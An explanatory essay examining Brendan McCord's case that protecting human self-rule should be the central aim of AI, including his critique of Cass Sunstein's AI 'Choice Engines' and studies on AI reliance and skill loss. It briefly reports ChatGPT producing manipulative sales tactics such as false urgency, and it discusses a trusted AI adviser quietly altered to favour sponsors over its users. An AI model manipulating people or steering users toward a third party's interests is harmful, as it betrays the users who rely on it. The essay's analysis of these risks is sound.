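# Brendan McCord's argument that human autonomy should be the central aim of AI development

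## What does McCord mean by autonomy, and why does he put it first?

Brendan McCord is an American technology entrepreneur and the founder and chair of the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit in Austin, Texas, that teaches and funds people who build artificial intelligence. He argues that AI developers should aim first of all to protect and strengthen people's capacity to direct their own lives. He worries that if an AI gives good advice often enough, people may stop forming their own judgments, and after some years may no longer be able to. This worries him more than systems that malfunction, escape control or serve bad people, which are the subject of much of the public argument about AI risk.

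McCord came to philosophy late. He served as a submarine officer and spent 610 days underwater, as he recalled in a 2026 Q&A on the Cosmos Institute blog. He later wrote the US Defense Department's first AI strategy. He also founded the department's first applied AI organization and two AI companies that sold for $400 million, according to the introduction to *Will AI Enhance Human Freedom and Happiness* (McCord and Trout). Around the time of those sales, his second child was born, and one night he found that he could not fill a single sheet of paper with what he believed. He began reading philosophy for three or four hours every evening, and Cosmos grew out of that reading.

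The Cosmos Institute has three commitments: truth-seeking, autonomy and decentralization. It offers small grants for AI prototypes that serve any of them. By truth-seeking McCord means staying open to evidence that one is wrong. By decentralization he means spreading power widely enough that people can try things, fail and leave, so that a single mistake doesn't affect everyone. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing an interview with McCord, paired reason (an earlier name for truth-seeking) with John Stuart Mill, decentralization with Alexis de Tocqueville and autonomy with Aristotle. But in his own essays, McCord draws mainly on Mill and Tocqueville when he writes about autonomy.

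### Autonomy and agency

McCord's definition of autonomy has changed over time. In *Tool or Tyrant*, his remarks at a 2024 event in Athens on Aristotle and AI, he defined it as "the state of being free in one's mind and in one's actions", which covers both inner freedom and independence from coercion by others. By February 2026, his definition no longer included freedom from coercion. In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an attack on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposal for AI systems that steer people toward better choices, McCord returns to the word's Greek roots and defines autonomy as self-rule. A person has autonomy when she uses her own judgment to set the standards by which she chooses. He contrasts this with agency, the capacity to get what one wants. More options and better results increase a person's agency, whoever set the standards.

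McCord's everyday example is buying a car. Suppose a woman asks an AI system which car to buy, and it picks a better one than she would have found alone, so her agency has grown. But someone or something had to decide how much extra safety is worth in money, and whether the pleasure of driving should count at all. If she decided this and gave the system her priorities, she used it as a tool. If the system inferred her priorities and she accepted its answer without asking about them, the standard for a "good" car came from the system, and she exercised less autonomy than if she had muddled through by herself. McCord concedes that doing this once is trivial, but he worries about a person who does it for every important choice over a decade.

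Some people already live a little like this. In *Transcript for Interview with Brendan McCord on Autonomy and AI*, Johnathan Bi (2025), who runs Cosmos with McCord, describes a clever friend who asks ChatGPT where to eat, what to text women on dating apps and what to do each day. Bi says the restaurants are better than the ones the friend finds for himself. This is one anecdote, but it shows why the distinction is useful, because counting the friend's good dinners would not reveal a problem.

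McCord gave another definition of autonomy in the Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine*, a few months after the essay on nudging, calling it the "cultivated capacity to author your own reasoning". This definition is more demanding, because a buyer who fixes her own priorities but leaves the comparison of models to an AI has set her own standards without doing all of her own reasoning. McCord does not dwell on the difference, but it matters because nobody can do all of their own reasoning. The Cosmos Institute's *Content Highlights* include *In Defense of Self-Direction*, an essay on autonomy in Tocqueville, Aristotle and Mill, and one reader raised this point in the Cosmos Institute's comments. The reader wrote that modern life depends on specialists, so people can learn autonomy in a few niches at best, and asked whether that is enough.

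McCord has a decent answer if autonomy means self-rule in the strict sense. A patient can leave the pharmacology to her doctor and still decide for herself whether a longer life is worth a year of nausea. The answer is incomplete, since experts often settle questions of value while seeming to settle questions of fact, and a patient may not notice. Still, the strict sense is the better definition because, under it, seeing a doctor does not always mean giving up autonomy.

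### What he takes from Aristotle, Mill, Tocqueville and Humboldt

McCord takes from Aristotle the distinction between things people pursue for their own sake, such as friendship, thought, making things and bodily exertion, and things they pursue because they are useful. An AI can supply a finished poem but not the activity of writing one. Tools are useful things, and a good life needs many of them, but McCord adds, also from Aristotle, that needing a tool makes a person vulnerable. His examples range from writing, which Plato thought would weaken memory, to the automatic toilet flusher, which removes "the tiniest act of virtue". But few people would give up writing to get a better memory back, so a tool can be worth using even if it weakens a capacity.

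McCord rejects Aristotle's view that law should enforce a ranking of human purposes. He thinks markets and individual rights have done more for human flourishing than any such law, and he credits them with modern medicine and widespread leisure. But he still uses Aristotle to remind liberals what these goods are for.

McCord draws on Mill's *On Liberty*, which offers more than one reason to let people choose for themselves. One is that each person knows her own circumstances best, but an AI with access to her medical records and spending history might undermine that. Another is that choosing trains perception, judgment and moral preference, which, like muscles, are "improved only by being used". A machine's better information doesn't weaken this second reason, and McCord builds on it. His argument therefore depends on whether judgment does waste away when people stop exercising it, a factual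 question that Mill's first reason doesn't raise.

McCord takes his political picture from Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s and wrote *Democracy in America*. Tocqueville feared what later writers call soft despotism, a mild and caring power that keeps people dependent without coercing them. He thought citizens might welcome it because it relieved them of the trouble of thinking. McCord emphasizes what Tocqueville called "forms", the procedures that make people wait between wanting something and getting it. For example, a jury has to deliberate before anyone punishes the accused. Such delays annoy people, but on McCord's reading they also give people practice in governing themselves.

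McCord illustrates the danger with an invented journalist, Elena, who starts by asking an AI to summarize long documents and ends up letting it shape her stories. She writes faster, which delights her editor, but her rivals consult the same system and get the same consensus, so nobody writes the story that would have overturned it. The example connects soft despotism with another of Tocqueville's fears, the pressure of majority opinion on independent thought. McCord also considers the objection that teachers and parents shape people's judgment too. He replies that a good teacher prepares pupils to do without her, whereas the power Tocqueville described would keep people dependent forever. This distinction provides a usable test, which an AI tutor could in principle pass.

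McCord's emphasis has changed since his debate with Bernhardt Trout, a professor of chemical engineering at MIT. Trout took the pessimistic side and proposed to set aside AI "going haywire" and look at what it does to people when it works as intended. McCord took the hopeful side, favoring AI that would connect many people and machines through markets, much as prices coordinate strangers. Both worried in that debate about people who give up thinking, and McCord warned of soft despotism, but by 2026 Trout's question had become McCord's main one.

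McCord takes the idea of self-formation from Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian philosopher and statesman. On this view, people discover and develop their latent capacities largely through work they have chosen. In the Cosmos Institute's *AI vs. the Self-Directed Career*, McCord infers that a system which optimizes a person's path may deprive her of the experience that would have formed her. He adds that people can lose the desire to direct their own lives along with the ability, so they may not miss what they have lost. He calls where this could lead "autocomplete for life": AI suggests a person's next job or purpose as it now suggests the next word.

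As a precedent, McCord points out that about 80% of free workers in early America were self-employed, compared with about 10% of Americans today. This is weak evidence because the figure leaves out enslaved people, who had the least self-direction. It also measures whom people work for, not how much judgment they exercise, and a salaried surgeon may exercise more judgment than a tenant farmer did.

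### The argument that autonomy comes first

A reader could accept all of this and still care more about health, equality or obedience to God. McCord's argument for the ranking dates from the 2026 question-and-answer session. A questioner pointed out that China's AI strategy is also coherent and philosophical, only from different premises, and asked what made Cosmos's values more than a "well-packaged preference". McCord's answer in the Cosmos Institute exchange runs roughly as follows:

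1. A moral view has legitimate force over a person only if that person can genuinely endorse it.
2. To endorse a view is to reflect on it, evaluate it and take it on as one's own, which is more than inheriting it or obeying it.
3. Doing that requires autonomy.
4. Therefore any moral view with legitimate force over a person depends on that person's autonomy.

McCord concludes that autonomy makes moral commitment possible, so it is not just one preference among others. Even views that rank autonomy low rely on it. McCord thinks Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total effect on happiness, reduces individual judgment to a sum. Yet Bentham used his own judgment to develop the theory, and everyone who adopts it uses theirs to do so.

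The weak point is the opening premise, specifically the words "legitimate force". A man might be brought up so brutally that he cannot see anything wrong with cruelty, and so cannot endorse a rule against it. Most people would say that he still ought not to be cruel, and that others may stop him. If McCord means that a moral truth binds only those who can endorse it, the premise is very hard to believe. If he means that nobody sincerely *holds* a moral view without making it their own, the premise is plausible, but then the argument is about sincerity, and it is less clear why sincerity should outrank everything else.

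The same gap appears in the case McCord himself calls a genuine challenge. In the Ash'ari school of Islamic theology, an act is right because God commands it, not because reason independently finds it right. McCord replies that a person who freely chooses to submit is doing something categorically different from a person who never had the choice. That is true, but an Ash'ari theologian could agree and still hold that the command binds people who refuse it, so its force doesn't come from endorsement. McCord explains what makes submission admirable but doesn't challenge the theologian's account of where obligation comes from.

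The collectivist says that social harmony is the true precondition, since no individual life goes well in a collapsing society. McCord grants that this is partly right, but answers that unless people take part in judging the terms of their social order, harmony is imposed on them and is not a good they share. A committed collectivist would deny that. A more awkward problem for McCord is that her argument has the same form as his, since each names something that other goods depend on and concludes that it comes first. If that form of argument is good, it puts at least two things first, autonomy and social harmony.

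This suggests that the argument's form is flawed. Food is a precondition of playing the violin, but nobody infers that eating is a higher good than music. McCord anticipates the objection that autonomy might be only instrumentally necessary. He calls that view "unstable" because the goods autonomy serves become moral goods *for a person* only if she can take them on as her own. Even if he is right, it follows only that everyone needs enough autonomy to endorse a way of life, not that more autonomy beyond that point is worth more than additional health or safety. The woman who let an AI choose her car can still reflect on whether to be a Christian or a utilitarian. So the argument supports a minimum level of autonomy that no AI should push people below, but it doesn't establish autonomy as the central aim. For that, McCord would have to show that small acts of delegation add up until people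 fall below the minimum.

McCord applies his premises to Confucianism, Christianity and Marxism alike, but how widely they hold is also open to question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, the belief that individual autonomy is a basic moral value is "very much a modern development" in the Western tradition, and it remains controversial. This history does not refute McCord, since a precondition can hold without anyone having noticed it, but it does make it harder to present autonomy as neutral ground that older traditions already share.

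McCord's claims are more modest than the word "first" might imply. He says truth-seeking has a "similar status" to autonomy, and he thinks the commitments need each other. He says autonomy turns into self-righteousness without truth-seeking and into domination without decentralization. His cautionary example is Johann Gottlieb Fichte, the German philosopher who extended the ideal of self-determination from persons to nations and ended up defending a closed state with a special German mission. McCord does not claim to have a "one true final doctrine", and he calls his judgment that China's approach will prove brittle "a bet, not a proof".

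### Against the pessimists and the accelerationists

McCord explained his disagreement with other schools of thought in 2024, in the Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*. He uses "existential pessimism" to mean both the fear that superintelligent AI may kill everyone and the movements that have developed this fear: longtermism, effective altruism and the rationalist community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. Accelerationists believe that technology should advance and the economy should grow as fast as possible.

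McCord criticizes the accelerationists for having no account of what progress is for. Some of them treat humanity as a stage in a physical process that may end with machines taking over. In that view, the individual whom technology was supposed to liberate no longer matters.

McCord argues that the pessimists focus on the extreme case and overlook ordinary harms such as isolation and propaganda. He also objects that they base decisions on a tiny probability multiplied by an infinite loss. Some of their remedies, he says, would concentrate power. He reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom as recommending a single worldwide authority, which would administer people's needs for them even if all went well. On LessWrong, a forum where many of these pessimists gather, McCord added that a pause in AI development is impossible in an open society and also unwise, and asked readers to imagine a pause before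 Darwin or Einstein.

The complaint about concentrated power is the most serious, because preventing catastrophe conflicts with preserving self-government. The other complaints are weaker. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in ten doesn't need to invoke infinite stakes to be alarmed. And pausing work on a dangerous machine is different from pausing biology, because Darwin's theory could not have killed people as such a machine could.

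People who fear extinction can also reply that the dead have no autonomy. McCord reports their premise that preserving life is "preconditional to fulfilling any needs and desires". He puts autonomy before other values mainly because he sees it as a precondition for them, and by the same reasoning survival comes before autonomy. If he rejects that reasoning, he loses his main reason for putting autonomy first. He could say that autonomy is part of what makes something a moral good for a person, while being alive only allows her to have it, but that distinction is not much help to someone deciding which danger to tackle first. McCord does not deny the danger of extinction. He says that Cosmos encourages work on species-level catastrophes, and asks that the remedies be gradual and decentralized. That is a sensible position on method, but it leaves open what to do if such remedies turn out to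 be too slow.

R. J. Snell criticized McCord on different grounds in *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, fall 2024). Snell welcomed McCord's search for a third way but found his idea of philosophy too thin to provide one. McCord had written that reason must act "as an umpire" among competing views. Snell objected that an umpire has to know the purpose of the game. He argued that reason used only as an umpire can check whether an argument is consistent but cannot determine what a good human life is, and without some view about that, nobody can say whether a given use of AI is a benefit or a harm. Reading the great books will not supply that view, in his account, because they disagree. Snell recommended the Aristotelian tradition, which has a substantive account of human nature and its purpose.

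McCord begins to answer this in his Athens remarks, where he calls for a "classically rooted conception of human vitality" and lists the activities that make life good in themselves. He therefore has an Aristotelian view of the good, but it is thinner than Snell's. McCord says it need not rest on any purpose built into nature, while Snell thinks modern ethics cannot do without that part of Aristotle. In *Greatness and the Machine*, McCord also insists that no builder of AI can tell people what their lives are for.

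McCord has reason to keep his account thin. The endorsement argument was supposed to appeal to Confucians and Marxists as well as to admirers of Aristotle, and every substantive claim about the good life will lose some of them. But if that argument justifies only a minimum of autonomy, he has to base the case for anything more on Mill's and Humboldt's belief that a life of developed judgment is a better life, which is a disputed view about the human good. Snell readily admits that his Aristotelianism is one tradition among several and will not persuade everyone, and McCord would have to admit the same about the priority of autonomy.

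## Why not let AI decide, if it decides better?

"Autocomplete for life" is the extreme form of what McCord calls AI deference, which means accepting an AI's judgment about what to do in place of one's own, rather than using the AI as a tool. He illustrates it with a joke post on X about "Claude Boys", high-school students who constantly asked Anthropic's AI model Claude what to do and who "live by the Claude and die by the Claude". In the Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* (August 2025), McCord dates the joke to late 2024 and reports that hundreds of people online then adopted the identity in earnest.

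The students in the post were fictional. In the comments on the Cosmos Institute essay, a reader said he had made the post by doctoring an older one about "coin boys", and another reader linked to a version on X from January 2025. Yet in October 2025, McCord wrote in the Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* about kids who had decided to outsource their entire lives to Claude. The meme shows people find the idea easy to imagine, but it isn't evidence that teenagers live this way.

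### The case for deference

McCord takes this question seriously. If an AI system judges better than people do, refusing its judgment can look like vanity. The case for deferring to AI starts from what forecasters call the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar cases instead of from one's own impression of the case at hand. Engineers do this with failure rates and insurers with risk statistics. Defenders of deferring to AI extend the method to ethics. McCord points out that Kant and Rawls also asked people to judge from an impartial standpoint, but each person had to imagine that standpoint and do the reasoning, whereas an AI would supply the judgment ready-made.

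McCord then gives four arguments for his opponents' side. The first is that people neglect scale. One identifiable victim moves them more than thousands of statistical deaths, and they discount a future in which trillions of people might live. The second is that people are morally confused, because their intuitions evolved for life in small tribes. The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks humanity should assume it has "almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like". The third is that people fail to coordinate on problems such as pandemics and climate change, so perhaps software should have the role that Hobbes gave to an all-powerful sovereign. The fourth is that people fail to satisfy their own preferences, for example by eating and drinking too much. If people end up healthier and happier when an algorithm guides them, someone who favors deferring to AI can call the wish to choose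 for oneself another bias.

McCord's main reply is that these arguments treat a good life as a set of results, but choosing is itself part of living well. Even perfect results would leave people undeveloped if they had done none of the work to reach them. He accepts that some people will choose badly and that some of their failures will not end well.

This reply combines two separate claims, that choosing has value in itself and that it trains people to choose. If a dying woman has one decision left, whether to spend her last week at home or in a hospice, and an AI makes it for her, she loses no training she could use, but most people would still think she had lost something. McCord needs the first claim, because if good AI advice were always available, people would rarely need the ability to choose without it.

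The reply works best against the argument from people's own failed preferences, because the person who suffers from the mistake also learns from it. It is much weaker against the arguments from scale and coordination. A family whose house floods gains nothing from the self-development of the officials who neglected the levee. McCord also answers those arguments by saying that people have special obligations to family and friends which no impartial calculation can discharge for them, and that some goods, such as family love and the relief of distant suffering, can't be measured on a common scale. But officials have to choose between levees and hospitals whether or not a common scale exists. His better point is that a society becomes fragile when everyone follows one decision rule, because nobody is trying anything else.

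McCord responds to the argument from moral confusion by pointing out that people who have almost no idea what the best future looks like can't be confident that maximizing expected value is the right rule to give a machine. Letting the AI choose the rule too, as a defender of deference might propose, would require people to recognize a good answer to the question that confuses them.

McCord developed his account of moral judgment in his October essay on Adam Smith. Smith thought people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it, and that they learn to do this by living among others. McCord objects to replacing the imagined spectator with a chatbot because the effort of imagining is what builds a conscience. He compares relying on the chatbot to trying to get stronger by sending someone else to the gym. He often turns to AI when his four-year-old asks why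 the ocean is salty, because it explains this better than he could. But when one of his children asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two, McCord wants to fumble through the answer himself, since parent and child both learn from the attempt.

The example separates facts from moral judgments, but Smith's theory leaves some room for AI in moral judgments too. If people form their inner spectator by encountering other people's views, an AI's opinion could be another view they encounter. McCord grants that judgment develops through contact with other perspectives. He objects to treating the AI's verdict as final, a mistake a father could also make with a priest or a newspaper columnist.

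### Sunstein's Choice Engines

Few people who favor AI guidance want AI to rule them. Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge* and is a former White House regulatory official, wants AI to give advice that people remain free to ignore. Sunstein (2016) explains in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that a nudge steers people without removing options or adding significant costs, so a warning counts as a nudge but a tax doesn't. He gives the example of a GPS, which suggests a route to a place drivers have chosen and doesn't penalize them for ignoring it. He adds that someone always has to arrange the options, just as every menu puts some dishes near the top, so people have never chosen free of influence.

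Ordinary nudges treat everyone alike, so they often miss the people who need them. In *Brave New World?* (2024), Sunstein reports that calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people without it, and that the average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. He proposes "Choice Engines", systems that learn something about a person and recommend what to choose. For example, someone who wants a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours would get a short list.

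An AI-powered engine could also correct for mistakes. A study that Sunstein cites found that car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. An engine might therefore start a buyer's list with a car that costs $800 more and saves $8,000 over ten years, while still letting her see the others.

In *Liberal AI* (2026), the paper McCord attacks, Sunstein argues that such engines can preserve autonomy, respect dignity and help people overcome ignorance and bias, so liberals in the tradition of Mill and Hayek can welcome them. He also warns that an engine might be crude or have its own biases, or that its designers might use it to exploit people. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it produced ten tactics, including false urgency and a very high opening price that makes the next one look reasonable. Sunstein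 wants governments to update consumer protection law for AI, and in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025) he discussed a right not to be manipulated.

He supports free choice but calls it "only a presumption", and the stronger engines he describes would make people click through several warnings or would forbid some options altogether. To his credit, McCord attacks the mild version, which keeps every option open and is the hardest to object to.

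### McCord's answer

McCord accuses Sunstein of using only half of Mill's argument, the half about who has the best information. He quotes Sunstein's own remark that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic", and takes the neglected "music" to be the training that people get from choosing. If a choice engine picked a better car for a buyer, Sunstein would count that as a gain in welfare. McCord objects that this leaves out the practice in choosing that the buyer missed.

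McCord makes a similar complaint about Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that markets use knowledge scattered among millions of people. If the task were only to gather that knowledge, a good enough AI might do it better than a market. McCord replies that people create much of this knowledge by trying things and living with the consequences, so if an AI spares them from trying, some of it will never exist.

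McCord uses Hayek's work on markets fairly, but he applies Hayek's account of coercion too broadly. Hayek wrote that coercion "eliminates an individual as a thinking and valuing person", and McCord says a helpful machine could do the same without coercing anyone. But Hayek adds in the same sentence that coercion makes the victim a tool for another person's ends, which a machine that served its user's own ends would not do.

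McCord is more persuasive when he asks who defines the unbiased chooser. Sunstein wants engines to steer people toward what they would choose if "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases". Suppose a buyer turns down the car that would save her $8,000. She may be neglecting her future, or she may love the other car and think it worth the money. To correct her, the engine must classify her choice as a bias or a preference, and that classification determines whether she has made a mistake. A GPS avoids this problem because the driver enters the destination, but an engine that infers what the buyer "really" wants is, in effect, picking the destination too.

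Parts of Sunstein's work support McCord here. Sunstein acknowledges that accusing someone of "present bias", or giving too little weight to the future, assumes that her future self is the same person and deserves her concern. He accepts this philosophical assumption, but a buyer might not. He also imagines offering people a choice between a simple engine and a detailed one, and perhaps assigning them by default to whichever the AI predicts they would pick if informed and unbiased. In that case, even a person's choice of adviser would start from the adviser's prediction about her.

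The economist Robert Sugden had already criticized the standard that Sunstein and his co-author Richard Thaler set for nudges, which is to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". The phrase can refer to the judgment a person actually makes, which is clearly hers, or to the one she would make under better conditions, which is not clearly hers. Sugden argued that Sunstein and Thaler switch between these interpretations and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had stuck to either.

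But McCord goes too far when he says that the engine *necessarily* defines the ideal. The laptop buyer set her own limits on price and weight. Sunstein also describes engines that would rank cars both with and without their environmental costs, so that a buyer could see how much the ranking depends on that value. A buyer who used an engine this way would be using a tool in McCord's sense.

### Constitutional drift and the self-reinforcing loop

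McCord uses the term "constitutional drift" for what happens when the system that advises a person gradually takes over setting her priorities. (The term is unrelated to Claude's constitution, the Anthropic document.) At first her preferences are her own. But each recommendation she accepts shapes what she wants next, until the system's recommendations match preferences it helped form. To her, this feels like becoming more rational.

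He also describes a loop that speeds up the drift. The more she defers to the engine, the less she practices and the further she falls behind it, which makes it more reasonable to defer again.

Suppose a woman gets 70% of her important decisions right, while an engine would get 80% right. She would do better by deferring to it. But suppose each year without practice also lowers her own accuracy by two percentage points. On her own, she would be right 60% of the time after five years and 50% after ten. The engine's advantage would have grown from 10 points to 30 without the engine improving, so each year of deferring would give her more reason to defer.

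The loop depends on the assumption that disuse lowers her accuracy. The table shows how the outcome after ten years of deferring changes if that assumption changes. These numbers are also invented.

| Effect of deferring on her own judgment | Her accuracy after ten years | Engine's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| She loses 2 points a year | 50% | 30 points |
| No effect | 70% | 10 points |
| She learns from the engine's explanations and gains 1 point a year | 80% | None |

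If deferring doesn't affect her judgment, she still has a reason to defer, but that reason never gets stronger. If she learns from the explanations, she eventually stops needing the engine. McCord cites recent studies of students and software developers as early signs of decline, and the case for the loop is only as strong as that kind of evidence.

The same example is a problem for McCord even if judgment does decline. Over ten years of deferring, the woman gets 80 decisions right instead of 70. If the engine then disappeared and her judgment never recovered, she would get five right each year instead of seven, and it would take five years to cancel out the ten extra right decisions. So if only results count, deferring can be worthwhile even for someone whose judgment declines. To show that it isn't, McCord has to say either that self-rule matters apart from results or that the engine is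 likely to start working against her interests.

The arithmetic also assumes that decisions have right answers that don't depend on the engine. For a choice of career, there may be no right answer apart from what the person wants. Suppose a user agrees with 80% of the engine's recommendations at first, and her tastes shift so that the figure rises by two percentage points a year. After ten years she would agree with all of them, and the engine's designers could report a perfect record even though its advice had never improved. Spouses' tastes can also converge over a long marriage, so growing agreement doesn't prove that a user has lost self-rule, but her satisfaction is poor evidence that she has kept it.

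### Why a benign adviser might leave people exposed

McCord has a reason to fear that engines will come to work against their users. He writes that "Sunstein's liberal AI creates the prey that his illiberal AI hunts." People who have trusted a good adviser for years have formed a habit that a bad one would exploit, and they have lost some of the judgment they would need to notice the change.

The invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that after ten years a new owner alters the engine to favor paying sponsors, so that it gives the right answer only 40% of the time. If the woman had kept her original 70% accuracy, she would get three more decisions right each year on her own than with the engine, and might well become suspicious. If her accuracy had fallen to 50%, she would get only one more right, and could easily put the difference down to bad luck.

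Sunstein would rely on regulation, and he could fairly reply that nobody expects shoppers to learn to detect contaminated food by taste. The sales tactics in ChatGPT's guide also work on people who have never used AI, so a well-designed engine might protect shoppers better than their own practice would. McCord's argument is strongest where one company can quietly alter an adviser that people already trust. Customers expect a car salesman to want their money, but they may not expect the same of an adviser that has served them well for a decade. Regulators would also find it harder to act if few users noticed the change and complained.

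McCord thinks the harm would fall unevenly. People brought up to deliberate would use AI as a tool, while others would let it decide for them, so the capacity for self-rule would become concentrated among those who already had it.

### Replies and objections

Sunstein does not appear to have replied to McCord. McCord described *Liberal AI* as a paper prepared for a lecture at Oxford, which the Institute for Ethics in AI scheduled for May 22, 2026, three months after McCord's attack. The abstract for the *Ethics in AI Fifth Annual Lecture* mentions neither McCord nor the loss of judgment. It discusses how AI can overcome human errors that produce discrimination and unfairness, and why AI can't remove randomness and contingency.

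Sunstein's older work contains a partial answer. McCord says that *Liberal AI* has no concept of autonomy beyond having options and getting good results. But in 2016 Sunstein called an essay by Chris Mills "broadly convincing", and Mills defined autonomy there as the capacity to determine and pursue one's own conception of the good, which is close to McCord's self-rule. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), Sunstein also conceded that the value of learning, and of developing one's own preferences and values, can be a reason to have people choose actively.

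Many people don't want to choose their own health or retirement plan, and Sunstein argues in the same paper that forcing them to can also be paternalistic. This is a problem for McCord, because a builder who designs an AI to withhold recommendations from people who ask for them, in order to preserve their judgment, overrides their decision about how to decide. Sunstein also found that most people rejected "predictive shopping", in which a seller uses records of their past choices to choose for them. This suggests that many people don't want to delegate even their shopping, though it doesn't show whether they would still refuse after years of good service.

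A reader of *Brave New Nudge* asked McCord in the Cosmos Institute comments when paternalism is justified, and gave the example of a family that locks the liquor cabinet to protect an alcoholic relative. McCord does not appear to have answered. If the relative asked for the lock while sober, McCord could easily reply that the family is enforcing a standard the relative set. He could say the same about an engine that keeps a user from snacking at 10 p.m. because she asked it to.

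If the relative never agreed to the lock, McCord could say that addiction has already damaged the relative's self-rule and that the lock helps restore it. Many people would accept that. But the family would then have to decide which of the relative's wishes come from real judgment and which from the addiction, and McCord criticized Sunstein for letting an engine make that kind of decision. So he couldn't object to every such decision, and would have to say who may make one and on what evidence.

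Another reader asked whether academics were the original "Citation Boys", since scholarship depends on deferring to other people's work. Self-rule in McCord's strict sense allows for that, as it does for a patient who trusts her doctor on pharmacology. But deference to AI could extend much further than deference to any human expert. Few patients ask their doctor whom to marry or which career to pursue. A single AI system could advise someone on those questions as well as on their health, and could give similar advice to millions of others.

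A more hopeful reader suggested that people could decide which parts of life to govern for themselves and delegate the rest, but worried that this might be a slippery slope. McCord already does something similar when he asks AI about the ocean but answers the question about the toy himself. His argument in *Brave New Nudge* is about a person who delegates every significant choice for a decade, so it gives no reason to object to someone who lets an engine pick her laptop and insurance but chooses her work and friends herself.

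Whether such a division would last depends on whether people who use their judgment on the choices they care about also keep it sharp for the rest. If they do, they can safely hand over many of those other choices. If judgment in an area fades without practice there, they may be unable to tell when an engine is handling those choices badly, or to take them back.

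## Does relying on AI weaken people's judgment?

The self-reinforcing loop in *Brave New Nudge* depends on three factual claims: that people's unaided ability falls when they use AI, that they don't notice, and that they then defer more. If they noticed, they could start practicing again, and if they deferred no more than before, they would have lost a skill without being caught in a loop. In the Cosmos Institute essay, McCord cites three studies as early evidence that all this is "already happening".

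### What students learn when they practice with AI

McCord's best evidence on unaided ability comes from a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school math students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). According to the psychology news site PsyPost, it took place in about fifty classrooms in the fall of 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. Some students practiced with "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used "GPT Tutor", which was instructed to withhold direct answers, and a control group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

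Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group in practice and 17% lower on the exam. McCord reports both numbers correctly, but he leaves out GPT Tutor. Students who used it scored 127% higher than the control group in practice and about the same on the exam. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gives the exam results in standard deviations, which allows comparison with other trials. The GPT Base group finished 0.19 standard deviations below the control group, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. The GPT Tutor group finished 0.01 standard deviations below the control group.

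The omission matters because both groups used GPT-4, so the harm came from how GPT Base gave help, not from AI itself. But the GPT Tutor result supports McCord in one respect. Those students more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than classmates without AI, so anyone who judged the tool by those scores would have badly overrated how much it taught.

The experiment also doesn't show atrophy. The students were still learning the material, so the exam measured how much they had learned, not whether they had lost something they once knew. The result fits McCord's warning about a generation that grows up with choice engines and never develops judgment better than it fits the case of an adult whose judgment wastes away over a decade.

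Later trials tested AI tutors inside ordinary teaching. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports an eight-week trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. In half of the classrooms, teachers used Gemini's tutoring feature in half of their math lessons, with students working in pairs. Those students' scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms, enough to move a median student to about the 60th percentile, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice as large. Students mainly wanted direct answers in only 5% of conversations. Students who started out stronger gained more, which fits McCord's prediction that AI will favor people who already have good habits of thought. However, Google points out that new classroom technology often widens such gaps.

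*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a much longer trial, run over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who were behind in math practiced on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with an AI tutor that coaches them without giving answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what the same exercises produce without AI. In the second year, the median student sent the tutor no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Easy access evidently didn't make these students dependent, but this is a weak test of McCord's fear because a tutor that doesn't give answers gives students little reason to rely on it.

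### Whether people notice

McCord next cites a study of software developers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

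McCord writes that the developers were slower "while believing they were 24% faster", a gap of 43 percentage points. But the 24% was their forecast before doing the work. Afterward they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, which makes the gap 39 points. The error barely affects his point, since the developers still thought AI had helped when it had slowed them down.

A more serious problem is that Becker and colleagues measured how long tasks took with and without AI, but didn't test whether using AI had made anyone a worse programmer without it. The result also doesn't quite fit the loop, because there a person defers to an engine that really does decide better than she does, while these developers relied on a tool that slowed them down.

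The tools have also improved. METR (2026), the research organization that ran the trial, reported in February that AI was probably speeding developers up. In a new experiment, ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges include no effect. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025.

People may also be able to correct their own estimates. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that this is because its staff knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. If that's right, feedback can at least partly correct the misperception McCord describes.

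The third study McCord cites, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), tested how accurately people judge their own performance when they use AI. In it, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT on each one. On average they got 13 right, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of people without AI, but they thought they had got 16.5. The overestimate was larger among people who rated their own technical understanding of AI highly.

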